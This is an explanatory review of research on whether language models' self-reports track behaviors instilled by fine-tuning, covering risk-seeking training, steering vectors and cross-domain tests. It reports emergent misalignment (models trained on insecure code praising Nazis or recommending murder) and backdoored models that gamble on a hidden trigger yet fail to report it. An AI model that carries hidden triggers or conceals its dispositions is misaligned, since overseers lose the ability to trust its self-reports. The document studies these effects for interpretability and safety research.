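# Whether the link between behavior and self-report in language models is specific to each domain or general

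## What it means for behavior and self-report to be linked, and how the link could be specific or general

Behavioral self-awareness is a language model's ability to describe a habit it learned in training, even though the training data never described that habit. In the standard case, researchers fine-tune a finished chat model, meaning they train it further on a small, specialized set of examples. Each example offers a choice between a sure gain and a gamble, say $50 for certain or an even chance of $100, and the answer is always the gamble. The word "risk" never appears in the examples. The researchers then start a new conversation, offer no gamble, and ask the model how it makes decisions. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), a model trained this way described its approach as "bold" and "risk-seeking".

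The training targeted only the model's behavior, in this case its choices. Its self-report, meaning what it says about its own dispositions when asked in a separate conversation, changed too. The coupling is the link that makes self-report follow behavior. Researchers have found couplings in several domains, which are kinds of behavior studied as a unit, such as making risky choices or writing insecure code. A model might have a separate mechanism for each domain, or one mechanism that turns any disposition into words. The answer affects how far checking a model's self-reports in one domain justifies trusting them in another.

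### The original experiments

Betley, Bao and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Tell Me About Yourself* (ICLR 2025). They fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on examples that display a policy without stating it, then asked the models about the policy with no examples in the prompt. Researchers call answering such questions out-of-context reasoning, because the evidence is in the training data and not in the conversation.

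The risk training set has only 288 multiple-choice questions, according to *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, a replication on the forum LessWrong. The questions are a little odd. For example, one offers a choice between posting a meme that will certainly get 100 likes and posting one that will get either 1,000 or none. Some models learned to always take the risky option, and others the safe one. The insecure code training set was larger, with 6,000 requests for things like a function that copies a file, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it.

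The remaining domain is a word game called Make Me Say. The model has to get a conversation partner to say a secret word, such as "ring", without using the word itself and without the partner working out what it is. The partner does not know about the game. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which reuses all three domains, describes these rules. Betley and colleagues removed the turn in which the partner says the word from the training transcripts, so the text never shows the goal. A comment under the LessWrong post also mentions "myopic" models, which tend toward short-sighted choices, in the paper's appendix.

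Betley and colleagues scored self-report with both multiple-choice and free-form questions. The prompts that Bozoukov and colleagues used in the same domains are broadly similar. Some ask for a one-word answer, such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?" Others ask for a rating from 0 to 100. For the word game, the model must pick its target word from a list of ten or give a dictionary definition of it. The self-report score is then the average rating or the share of answers that fit the trained behavior.

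Quanta Magazine reports that when the team asked the model fine-tuned on insecure code to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, it gave a rating of 15. It rated its alignment, meaning roughly how well its goals and conduct agree with what people want from it, at 40, although its fine-tuning had contained only code. The alignment rating led the team to test the model on ordinary questions, and its answers sometimes praised Nazis or recommended murder. The team named this emergent misalignment, which means broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task.

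In a podcast interview with Filan (2025), Owain Evans, the senior author, described a further test of whether models distinguish themselves from other characters. A model given only the risk training calls itself a risk-taker, but it also tends to attribute the same trait to "my friend Alice", about whom it knows nothing. If the training data also show Alice making cautious choices, the model calls itself bold and Alice careful. So models can tie a trait to one character when the training data distinguish between characters. Otherwise, training seems to increase something like riskiness in general, with the self-description as one instance of it. Any theory that gives a special role to a model's picture of itself has to explain why the model also attributes the trait to Alice.

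The weakest of the original results concerns backdoors, which are triggers that switch a behavior on. The team trained models to gamble only when the prompt contained an irrelevant feature, such as a greeting, and then asked them whether their behavior depended on a feature of this kind. On average, the backdoored models gave "yes" a higher probability than control models, whose choices were unrelated to the feature. Evans told Filan that results varied between training runs and that he could imagine the effect failing under a different setup. It did fail in the LessWrong replication on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The plain risk result came out much as in the original, but the model without this training reported a backdoor at least as often as the models that had one.

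Researchers also disagree about what a correct self-description proves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk result as one that requires privileged access to the model's own internals. Evans is more cautious. Another model that read the training data could predict that a model trained on it would be a risk-taker, and he told Filan "I think we don't really know" whether the ability is introspective. His caution seems right, and the Alice result supports it. If training strengthens a general concept of risk, and both choices and descriptions draw on that concept, the two can be linked without introspection.

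Counting domains also requires care, because "risk preference" and "economic choices" are largely the same dataset in this literature. Cocola (2025), an individual researcher who reran the experiment on GPT-4o, noticed that the original dataset is labeled "Economic Decisions" but covers all sorts of risk-taking. One question offers a choice between a galaxy with 100 stars to explore and one that has either 200 or none. If a model reports both a taste for risk and a taste for risky investments, the two reports therefore count as one piece of evidence.

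Cocola also trained models on bare lotteries, with random payoffs and probabilities and no story. The models learned the preference, but their self-descriptions were much noisier, and the most frequent word was "optimistic" whether the training had favored risk or safety. This was one small rerun, but it suggests that the strength of the link depends on how vividly the training data evoke a trait that people have words for, and that models can learn a behavior equally well yet describe themselves quite differently.

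### Activations, adapters and steering vectors

Researchers can look for the coupling inside a model by studying its activations. A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes each through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for every token, which is a list of usually thousands of numbers. One can treat this list as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Work on self-report mostly assumes that a trait corresponds to a direction in this space. For risk-taking, this would mean that the further an activation lies along the risk direction, the riskier the model's choice.

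What turns one activation into the next is a set of matrices, the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes them. A cheap way of doing so is a LoRA adapter, which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition. Let W be a frozen matrix with d rows and k columns, and x the activation coming in. The adapted layer computes

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scale. Training changes only A and B. The number r is the rank, and it limits how many independent directions the adapter can write. At rank 1, B is a single column, so whatever the text, the adapter can only add a longer, shorter or reversed copy of that column. If d and k are both 4,000, a rank-1 adapter has 8,000 trainable numbers, against 16 million in the full matrix.

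An even simpler method is to add a fixed vector v, called a steering vector, to the activation h at some layer while the model runs, so that h becomes h + sv. The number s sets the strength, and a negative s pushes the activation in the opposite direction. Researchers can obtain v by averaging a model's activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other, or by training v to make the desired answers most probable. Both methods are closely related to fine-tuning, since Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that an adapter trained on the risk data essentially adds one such vector.

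Researchers compare two vectors using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, while (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random vectors almost always have a cosine similarity near 0. A low value doesn't prove that two vectors have different functions. When Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same task from different random starting points, the vectors had low cosine similarity with each other.

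The last tool is to remove a direction q, of length 1, from a vector x by computing x − (x·q)q, which is perpendicular to q. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, distinguish two places to do this. Removing q from a steering vector before adding the vector to the model's activations tests whether its effect came from an overlap with q. Removing q from the activations themselves, at every layer and token, tests whether anything computed along the way depends on q. Two steering vectors that start out perpendicular have no overlap to remove, but they can still depend on the same computation a few layers later.

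### Four hypotheses

Kocielnik and colleagues describe a narrower version of this problem, within the single trait of risk-taking. When a model's questionnaire answers disagree with its choices, the answers and choices may come from different internal representations, or from one representation that separate pathways read out differently. The mismatch may also be an artifact of asking in two different settings. Comparing prompts with outputs cannot show which explanation is correct. Across several domains, representations and pathways can combine in more ways, and four hypotheses cover most of what researchers have proposed or tested.

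If the link is as specific as possible, each domain has its own. Risk-taking would have one direction and its own way of affecting what the model says about itself, insecure code would have a different direction and a different way, and the two would share only what the model needs to produce any English sentence. Separate links could arise because models learn from human text, in which gamblers describe themselves as gamblers and careless programmers admit to careless code. A model could learn either association without the other.

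The trait directions may also be separate, with a single reporting pathway that reads them all. The pathway would be whatever computation turns "this trait is high" into "I am like this", and it would work for any trait that reached it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide suggestive evidence for this in *Introspection Adapters*, where they trained a single LoRA adapter that makes many differently fine-tuned models describe their own behaviors. But training on self-descriptions may build a pathway that the models lacked, and Shenoy and colleagues note that current models often give unreliable self-reports without such training.

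A stronger claim is that the model has a single self-model, meaning one internal representation of what it is like that both behavior and self-report draw on in many domains. Some of Cocola's findings fit this claim. After the risk training, GPT-4o tended to give "edgier" answers on topics unrelated to gambles, including a preference for conspiracy media. When Cocola trained a model toward risk and then back toward safety, the wider shift in persona rose and fell with the risk-taking. But a change in edginess could produce the same pattern without any representation of the self, and the Alice test is evidence for this explanation.

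That leads to the hypothesis of a shared broader trait, in which the link only appears general because training in either domain raises some third thing, such as harmfulness. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models either on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on the 6,000 pieces of insecure code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models rated their own harmfulness at 0.62 on average and the code models at 0.36, while the original models stayed close to 0. Trivia and code have no subject in common, so a single faculty of self-report could explain both results, but the data fit equally well if both kinds of training increased harmfulness and the models reported that. The same explanation could account for the alignment score of 40 out of 100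 from a model fine-tuned only on code.

Each hypothesis makes predictions about steering, about removal, and about training on one domain and testing on another. In the last case, researchers may train a behavior and then ask the model about a different behavior, or they may train the reporting itself and then test whether it improves on subjects left out of the training. The table gives the predictions for two domains, A and B.

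| Hypothesis | Add a vector from A, ask about B | Remove a component | Train on A, test on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate couplings | B's report stays put | Removing A's direction or its reporting route leaves B's report intact | Neither kind of training on A helps or changes reports about B |
| One reporting pathway | B's report stays put | Removing A's direction leaves B's report intact; disabling the pathway ends both reports | Training a behavior in A leaves reports about B alone; training to report A improves reports about B |
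| Single self-model | B's report shifts, and B's behavior too | Removing the self-model weakens reports and behavior in both domains | Training a behavior in A changes the self-description in B |
| Shared broader trait | B's report shifts only if B involves that trait | Removing the broader trait ends the transfer; reports specific to each domain survive | Transfer appears between, say, two harmful habits and stops at a neutral one |

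A successful transfer therefore does not establish a self-model. To distinguish a self-model from a broader trait shared across domains, an experimenter has to remove the trait first or choose domains that have little in common morally. Insecure code and the word game would make a better pair than insecure code and bad medical advice. A failed transfer is also ambiguous, because separate couplings and a single reporting pathway both predict it.

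### A worked example in three dimensions

In a hypothetical model, the activations have only three entries, h = (h₁, h₂, h₃). The risk vector is r = (1, 0, 0) and the insecure-code vector is c = (0, 1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0. The third entry stands for everything else, such as the topic. The model gambles more as h₁ grows and writes less secure code as h₂ grows.

For self-reports the model uses one matrix M with two rows, (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Applied to h, it gives two numbers, h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. A question about risk takes half the sum of these numbers, which is h₁. A question about code takes half their difference, which is h₂. Both reports are accurate, and each depends on both rows. (If each row served only one question, M would amount to two independent readers written one above the other.)

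When h = (1, 1, 4), the matrix gives (2, 0), and the model reports 1 for risk and 1 for insecure code. Adding the risk vector with strength 3 makes h = (4, 1, 4). The matrix then gives (5, 3), and the model reports 4 for risk and 1 for code. The model gambles more and describes itself as more of a gambler, but its report about code is unchanged. Removing c from r makes no difference, because r has no component along c. By both tests, the two couplings look independent.

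If every entry of M is set to zero, both reports fall to 0 whatever the activation is, but the model gambles as before because the gambling depends directly on h₁. If only the first row is set to zero, the matrix gives (0, 3) and the reports become 1.5 for risk and −1.5 for code, so damage to one part of the reader distorts both reports.

In a model with separate couplings, one reader copies h₁ and an unconnected reader copies h₂. Steering with the risk vector gives the same reports as before, 4 and 1. The difference shows only when someone disables the risk reader, which drops the risk report to 0 and leaves the code report at 1. In a model with a single self-model, both behaviors and both reports depend on h₃. Any vector that raises the risk report by 3 has to add 3 to h₃, which also raises the code report by 3.

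If trait vectors fail to transfer between domains, that rules out a single self-model, but it does not show whether each domain has its own link between behavior and self-report or all domains share one reporting pathway. Bozoukov and colleagues found very little transfer between risk and insecure-code vectors and took the representations to be specific to each domain. The trait vectors may well be specific, but adding them does not test whether the pathway that reads them to produce self-reports is specific too.

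A steering vector's failure to transfer between domains counts against a self-model only under two conditions. First, the vector must have worked through the representation in question. A vector that merely makes words like "risky" more probable could change the risk report without affecting any self-model, so its failure to transfer would not be evidence against one. It therefore helps to check that the same vector also changes choices. Second, "self-model" must mean a representation in which a change in one domain shows up in the others. If a self-model were instead a large store with an independent slot for each trait, trait vectors would not transfer between slots, and steering experiments could not distinguish it from separate directions with a common reader.

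Researchers have to intervene on the mechanism that produces self-reports to tell whether the link is specific or general. They can look for a component whose removal ends self-reports in many domains, or train self-reporting in some domains and test it in others. Removal experiments need controls because the component might be part of what the model uses to answer any question. If a model that can no longer report its taste for risk also fails to describe someone else or name the capital of France, the component does something more general than self-report.

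## How one added vector changes both choices and self-descriptions

Researchers understand the link between behavior and self-report best for risk. Wang and colleagues traced it in Gemma 3 12B to a single vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations changes both which options it chooses and how it describes itself. The team first published the risk experiments in the *Interim Research Report*, and their later paper extended them to tasks unrelated to the model's character.

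### From an adapter to a single vector

The team trained one copy of the model to take the risky option and another to take the safe one. They trained on 80% of the 288 questions and used the rest to check that the models had learned the preference. The risky option was A in some questions and B in others, so a model could not succeed by favoring a letter. The models reached about 97% accuracy on the held-out questions with a rank-4 adapter on every layer.

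To measure self-report, the team asked the model ten questions that call for a risky or a safe answer and compared the logits of the two answers. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. If the logit for "risk" is 1 higher than the logit for "safety", the model is about 2.7 times as likely to answer "risk" as "safety". The team left out the usual chat format because the model tended to reply in that format that a language model has no personality. The self-reports are therefore closer to the model's continuations of a text than to what a chatbot user would see.

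To find out how little of the model had to change, the team trained adapters on one layer at a time, and only on its MLP block, which transforms each token's activation separately. Adapting any single layer from about 18 to 28 was enough to change the model's choices. In the later paper, which used rank-64 adapters, an adapter on a single layer between about 20 and 30 also matched the all-layer adapter on self-report, with the best results near layer 22.

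Let δₜ be the vector that the adapter adds at token t. At rank 64, these additions could point in many different directions, depending on the text. To test whether they did, Wang and colleagues took the last 20 tokens of a training question and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about Nelson chasing the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar, then computed the cosine similarity for all 780 pairs of additions. Nearly all the similarities had absolute values close to 1, so δₜ is roughly cₜv, where v is a fixed vector and only the number cₜ varies. The adapter therefore adds approximate multiples of v even to a passage that doesn't involve a gamble.

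The team then extracted the vector. In one method, they scaled each δₜ to length 1, averaged the results, and set the length of the average to match the adapter's typical addition. In the risk task, adding the extracted vector to the model shifted both its choices and its self-descriptions. The team's layer-by-layer test of extracted vectors used a different task, called Functions, in which the model sees inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name and later has to describe the function. For f(x) = 3x + 2, the extracted vectors worked in early layers, but less reliably than the adapter.

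To interpret the safety vector, the team compared it with the vectors the model uses to compute each token's logit. The closest tokens included "cautious", "limiting" and a Chinese word for reducing, and the furthest included "thrilling" and "exhilarating". (The paper's top ten also includes "clarinet", so the match is loose.) Making words like "cautious" more probable could not by itself change the model's choices, because it makes them by answering only A or B.

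Finally, the team trained a vector directly, without an adapter. They froze the whole model, added a random vector to the output of the layer 22 MLP at the last token before the answer, and adjusted that vector until the model gave the desired letters. The model did even better on the held-out choices than with the layer 22 adapter, and on self-report the trained vectors did at least as well as the adapters. Bozoukov and colleagues later repeated both the extraction and the direct training for insecure code and the word game.

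Direct training is the most informative of these steps because it left the model's weights unchanged and its training signal came only from letters. So whatever computation turns a stronger representation of risk into a risk-seeking self-description must have existed in Gemma before training, which only supplied an input to it.

### A concept that many circuits use

Wang and colleagues explain the results with a "fuzzy hypothesis". The original model already represents the concept of risk, and many of its circuits (groups of components that together perform a task) use that representation. One circuit might compare two options, and another might complete sentences about preferences. Training on gambles finds a vector that strengthens the concept, because this is an easy way to get the letters right. The vector changes the output of every circuit that uses the concept, so the self-description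 changes as a side effect.

The other tasks support this explanation because they don't involve a self. In the Locations task, the model learns the distances and directions between various cities and one with a code name, such as "City 12345", and then has to identify that city. Adding a vector to the code name in layers 14 to 16 gave the model some success when the answer was Tokyo. In Functions, a vector added in an early layer let the model describe 3x + 2. If strengthening a concept explains how a model describes a function it has never seen written down, the same kind of explanation can apply to how it describes its own attitude to risk, and neither requires a self-model. The evidence for these tasks is less consistent than for risk. Adapters on all layers worked well for risk but had almost no success on the final tests of either task, probably because they overfitted. The team also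 couldn't interpret the Tokyo vector by comparing it with the model's vocabulary.

The Alice test only partly fits the hypothesis. A uniform push toward risk would explain why a model trained only on gambles tends to call Alice bold too, but not why a model trained on both characters calls itself bold and Alice careful. This second case, which Wang and colleagues did not study, is probably the best reason to think that some self-reports require more than a stronger concept.

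*The Assistant Axis* (2026) interprets the single-vector result as a sign that one direction can support both a trait and "metacognitive recognition" of it. The experiments don't establish such recognition, because a model with a strengthened concept of risk would call itself a risk-taker whether or not anything inside it detected the change in its behavior.

### The search for a separate self-awareness step

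Describing oneself might still involve a step that choosing does not. The team looked for such a step by comparing the ten self-report questions with three other sets: the same questions reworded to avoid "you", ten risky-or-safe choices in a new format, and ten of the held-out questions.

Removing "you" from the questions made little difference to the results. If the model had to use a representation of itself to answer "which do you prefer, safety or risk?", then "which is better, safety or risk?" should bypass that representation, and the training should affect the answer less. The team took the similar results as initial evidence against a separate mechanism for self-awareness.

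In the other test, the team added the extracted vector at each of the model's 48 layers in turn, at strengths from 0.001 to 2.048 in both directions, and recorded how far the answers moved. Roughly the same layers worked for all four sets of questions. A vector can only affect a circuit if it enters before the circuit finishes computing, so if self-reports used the concept of risk much later than choices did, the vector would still change self-reports but not choices at some late layers. The effective layers may have been slightly later for the self-report questions, but the same was true of the questions without "you" and the choices in a new format, which suggests that the format was responsible. The team concluded that self-report doesn't seem to happen in a different MLP from choice.

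A commenter on the *Interim Research Report* objected that fine-tuning might change both a tendency and, more weakly, the model's awareness of it, and that one vector could carry both changes. The vector did affect the self-report questions less than the choices. The commenter also doubted that removing "you" had removed the need for self-awareness, because "which is better, safety or risk?" is still about a general tendency. On this view, awareness might require "something else" that the experiments did not isolate.

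The authors agreed that their evidence was not conclusive, and said it would help to use a setting where the self-report question is less similar to the trained behavior. They did not accept the argument from effect size, because the sets contain completely different questions and a smaller shift on one therefore means little. They considered the pattern across layers a better basis for comparison.

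The authors are right about the effect sizes. But the pattern across layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because two separate circuits in the same layers would produce the same pattern. The commenter's doubt about the word "you" is reasonable, but it adds little to the case for self-awareness. If training shifts the answers to "which is better?" and "which do you prefer?" by similar amounts, the simplest explanation is that it changed how the model treats risk in general.

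### A behavior that depends on a trigger

In the Risk Backdoor task, the model should gamble only when the prompt contains a trigger. Both vectors and adapters reached about 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind, even though the team added a fixed vector at the last token whether or not the trigger was present.

The likely explanation involves attention, where the last token copies information from earlier tokens whose keys match its query. The added vector may change the query so that it matches the trigger's key. If the information at the trigger happens to point in the risk direction, the model copies it and gambles. Without the trigger, the model has no such information to copy. When the team restored the original model's queries at every layer, the trigger stopped working, which is preliminary support for this explanation.

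The models still failed to report the trigger, whether the team had trained an adapter or a vector. A second commenter suggested that the training might have caused this. In the first version of the experiment, the model learned to act safely whenever the trigger was absent. Admitting to a backdoor sounds unsafe, so the model may have learned to deny having one. But the team had also tried the setup of Betley and colleagues, where the model behaves normally without the trigger, and self-report failed there too. The team's remaining explanations were that the original result was luck or that Gemma 3 12B is too small.

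*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues for the claim that self-awareness degrades when a behavior is hidden behind a trigger. This is a fair summary of the result from one task on one model. The shared-concept explanation would also predict this failure. The model has a concept of risk that a vector can strengthen, and its circuits for self-description already use that concept. A slightly altered attention query is not a concept, and there was no reason for the original model to have developed a circuit that describes it. A model that could inspect its own dispositions directly should have done better, given how accurately its behavior followed the trigger.

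### Different vectors with the same effect

In the Risky/Safe task, the safety vector that the team trained directly had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the one they extracted from the adapter. The two are far more similar than random vectors would be, but the difference suggests that training doesn't always find a single representation of risk in the model. The trained vector was also harder to interpret, and its closest token was "titleImageUrl". Part of the difference may come from placement, since the adapter acted at every token and the trained vector only at the last one.

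In the Functions task, the team trained five vectors for one fixed function, each from a different random seed, and the vectors had low cosine similarities with one another. The learned vectors in this task were also unlike the obvious candidate, the model's average activation for the real concept minus its average activation for the code name. The paper does not compare seeds for risk.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a general reason for such results. For small changes, adding v to an activation changes the output logits by about Jv, where J is a matrix that depends on the later layers. If Jw = 0 for another vector w, then J(v + w) = Jv, so adding v + w has about the same effect as adding v. But v and v + w can point in quite different directions. If w is perpendicular to v and about 1.7 times as long, their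 cosine similarity is 0.5, the same as in the risk task.

They tested this on two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with traits such as formality and sentiment. Vectors from two extraction methods had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the resulting texts had similar trait scores. But in a separate check on formality in Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector moved the logits by 40.9, almost as far as the steering vector itself (43.7). Vectors that produce the same trait score can therefore still differ in their other effects. Similarly, two risk vectors that change choices equally might not change self-reports equally.

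This makes the original hypothesis harder to state precisely. Training may find one of many vectors that have much the same effect on later layers, rather than a unique vector for a concept. Researchers also need to know how much the vectors vary within each domain before they can interpret a low similarity between domains.

### What the explanation predicts for other domains

The result may be simple partly because of the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals on random web text. The difference in activations was fairly constant, even on the first few tokens, and revealed the subject of the training. When the team added this difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice, the model answered a harmless writing request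 with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

The team suspects overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a constant push toward that subject reduces the training error. Mixing in one part ordinary text for every ten parts training data weakened the effect considerably, although some models then learned the intended content less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues did not test the risk dataset, but it is very uniform, with 288 versions of the same choice. The single-vector explanation may therefore apply mainly to narrow fine-tuning. A disposition acquired from broad training could affect a model's self-reports in a more complicated way.

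If the shared-concept explanation is right, each concept in narrow fine-tuning should have its own vector. The layers that worked best do differ, with layer 22 for risk, layer 15 for Tokyo and layer 2 for 3x + 2. Insecure code should also have its own vector, and adding the risk vector should not change what the model says about its code, unless the model's concept of risk includes security holes. That is quite possible, since leaving a security hole in a program is risky.

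The explanation doesn't require a self-model, but it doesn't rule one out, because a self-model could be among the circuits that use the concept of risk. It is also compatible with either a single reporting pathway for all domains or a separate one for each, as long as the pathways existed before fine-tuning.

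## Testing risk and insecure-code vectors across domains

In November 2025, Bozoukov and colleagues tested whether adding risk vectors to a model changes what it says about its code, and whether adding insecure-code vectors changes what it says about risk. This is the most direct experiment so far on whether the link between behavior and self-report is specific to each domain. They also compared the vectors and removed the overlap between them, but most of the evidence comes from adding one domain's vectors while asking about the other.

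### The adapters and the vectors

The team first studied each domain separately, using Gemma 2 9B for risk, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B for insecure code and Gemma 2 27B for the word game, with "ring" and "spring" as the secret words. In each case they trained a rank-1 adapter on only one matrix, the down-projection at the end of a single layer's MLP block. The best layer was 19 for risk, 6 for code and 16 for the word game.

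In Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the down-projection turns 27,648 numbers into 5,120 (*Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*, 2024). The adapter therefore has 32,768 trainable numbers, compared with about 142 million in the full matrix.

The team obtained steering vectors in three ways. The simplest was to take B from the adapter. The team set the scale α to 256, so at rank 1 the adapter adds

256(Ax)B

to the activation, which is always a multiple of B.

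The second method was to run a prompt through the original model and the adapted one and compare their activations at each of the last 20 tokens:

Δhᵢ = hᵢ(adapted) − hᵢ(original)

The team then computed the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which they vary most.

In the third method, the team froze the model and trained a vector v directly, by minimizing

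L(v) = −log P(Y | X; v)

Here X is a prompt from the training set, Y is the desired answer, and P is the probability of that answer when v is added to the activations. For insecure code, Y is a program with a security hole.

Some of the self-report questions were indirect. In the risk domain, for example, the team told the model they had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and asked it which way it thought that was. In the word game, they asked for the title of a movie containing the word the model wanted the user to say. The scores below are the share of answers that fit the trained behavior.

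| Method | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large adapters on every layer | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| First principal component | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Directly trained vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A single vector worked about as well as the rank-1 adapter in every domain, which extends the finding of Wang and colleagues beyond risk. Scores for the word game fell slightly when the team moved from large adapters to small ones, perhaps because the game is a more complicated behavior. All of these scores measure self-report. The team describes the vectors as recovering the fine-tuned behavior, but does not report how often the steered models gambled or wrote insecure code.

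### The cross-domain results

Vectors from different models can't be compared directly, so the team trained Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on the risk data as well. This gave them three risk vectors and three code vectors for the same model, and nine cosine similarities between the two sets.

| | Code: B | Code: principal component | Code: trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk: B** | 0.02 | −0.27 | 0.06 |
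| **Risk: principal component** | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| **Risk: trained vector** | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The team describes these values as near zero. To check whether the small overlaps mattered, they removed the code direction and steered with the risk vectors again. Seven of the nine risk scores were 1.00, and the others were 0.96 and 0.92. When they removed the risk directions and steered with the code vectors, the code scores were between 0.82 and 0.87.

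Finally, they added one domain's vectors to the model and asked it about the other domain. With the three risk vectors, the code score was 0.22, 0.18 and 0.22, compared with 0.85 for the adapter trained on code. With the code vectors, the risk score was 0.11, 0.11 and 0.10. The corresponding score within the risk domain was 1.00, though in a different model, Gemma 2 9B. The scores of 0.92 to 1.00 after removal show that the risk vectors worked in Qwen too.

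Bozoukov and colleagues concluded that the representations are specific to each domain, and that models may be adopting "context-specific 'self-aware personas'" rather than developing a unified awareness. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, cite their paper as finding that a "content-specific vector" can capture the ability. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the cross-domain tests.

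### How small the cosine similarities are

Whether −0.27 is "near zero" depends on what one would expect from unrelated vectors. Suppose one vector has length 1 and a random direction in a space with d dimensions. The squares of its d entries add up to 1, so each square is 1/d on average. Its cosine similarity with a fixed direction behaves like one of these entries, and its typical size is 1/√d. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B has activations with 5,120 entries, which gives

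1/√5,120 ≈ 0.014

By this standard, −0.27 is about 19 times the typical chance value, and 0.19 is about 14 times. Six of the nine similarities are more than four times the typical value. The vectors are far from parallel, but they aren't as close to orthogonal as two random vectors would typically be.

This calculation assumes that the vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, which is probably wrong. Activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in most others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the activations of a model with 8,192 dimensions effectively occupied fewer than 100. If the risk and code vectors also lay within about 100 dimensions, the typical chance value would be 1/√100 = 0.1, and −0.27 would be less than three times that size. Nine independent comparisons would produce at least one value this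 far from zero about 6% of the time. So the largest similarity might reflect something the two domains share, or it might be due to chance.

The sign is also hard to interpret. If w is a principal component, −w is equally valid, so −0.27 could just as easily have been 0.27 unless the team fixed the sign by checking which way the vector steers the model.

The three similarities between vectors obtained by the same method are 0.02, 0.00 and −0.01, as expected by chance in 5,120 dimensions. All the larger similarities are between vectors obtained by different methods. This is the reverse of what one would expect, since two vectors from the same method could share its artifacts.

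Part of the explanation may be that the vectors came from different places in the model. A rank-1 adapter adds only multiples of B at its own layer, so the first principal component of the differences there must be B, up to length and sign. If the team had computed the component at that layer, the first two similarities in the top row would have the same absolute value, but they are 0.02 and −0.27. The principal components probably came from a later layer or a different adapter.

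Bozoukov and colleagues do not report which layers they used for the cross-domain comparison. In the separate experiments, the code vector worked best at layer 6 of 64, while the risk vector worked best at layer 19 of a different model. If the risk and code vectors came from different depths in Qwen, their low similarity could partly reflect how the model's representations change from layer to layer. Different depths would also affect the transfer test, because a vector that works at one depth may fail at another even in its own domain.

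The most important baseline for this comparison is the similarity between vectors from repeated runs within a domain, which was low in Wang and colleagues' Functions task. A similarity of 0.02 between risk and code vectors is strikingly low if two risk vectors from different runs typically have a similarity of 0.9, but it means very little if they typically have a similarity of 0.1.

### Why the removal test could hardly fail

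In the main text, the team describes removing the code component from the risk vector before adding it to the model. If v has length 1 and its cosine similarity with the code direction is c, what remains after removal has length

√(1 − c²)

For c = −0.27, this is √(1 − 0.073) ≈ 0.96, so removing the largest overlap in the table shortens the vector by only about 4%. Steering with what remains should work almost as well as steering with the full vector, whether or not the two domains share a mechanism. The overlap would have to be about 0.87 for its removal to halve the vector's length.

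B from the risk adapter and B from the code adapter have one of the smallest overlaps, a similarity of 0.02, so removing the shared component leaves 99.98% of the risk vector's length. The risk vector scored 0.96 after this removal but 1.00 after the team removed a larger component. If the team changed only the vector, the difference must be noise.

A vector that scores 1.00 may also be stronger than that score requires. A risk vector, for example, might lose a third of its length and still produce a risk-seeking answer every time. A better test would start with a vector just strong enough to produce such answers about half the time, so that any weakening would lower the score.

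The paper gives two descriptions of the complementary test, in which the team steers with code vectors. According to the caption, they remove the risk directions from the residual stream, the running activation that passes from layer to layer. This is the stricter of the two kinds of removal that Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish, and it would make the result much more informative. In the main text, however, the team describes both this test and the first as removing components from the vectors.

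The table for the complementary test may also contain a labeling error. Its rows are labeled as the risk vectors and its columns as the code vectors used for steering, but the scores depend almost entirely on the row (0.85 to 0.86, 0.82 to 0.83, and 0.87). If the labels are correct, the scores depended more on which risk direction was removed than on which code vector was used to steer. It seems more likely that the row and column labels are swapped.

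Even removing a direction from the activations might leave others with the same function. Ying and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, to study how models represent truth. They trained a probe to distinguish true from false statements in many domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left. The first five directions they found this way were perpendicular to one another, and all worked well across the domains. If self-report is similarly redundant, removing a single direction would have little effect even if every domain depended on the same information.

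### What the transfer scores need for comparison

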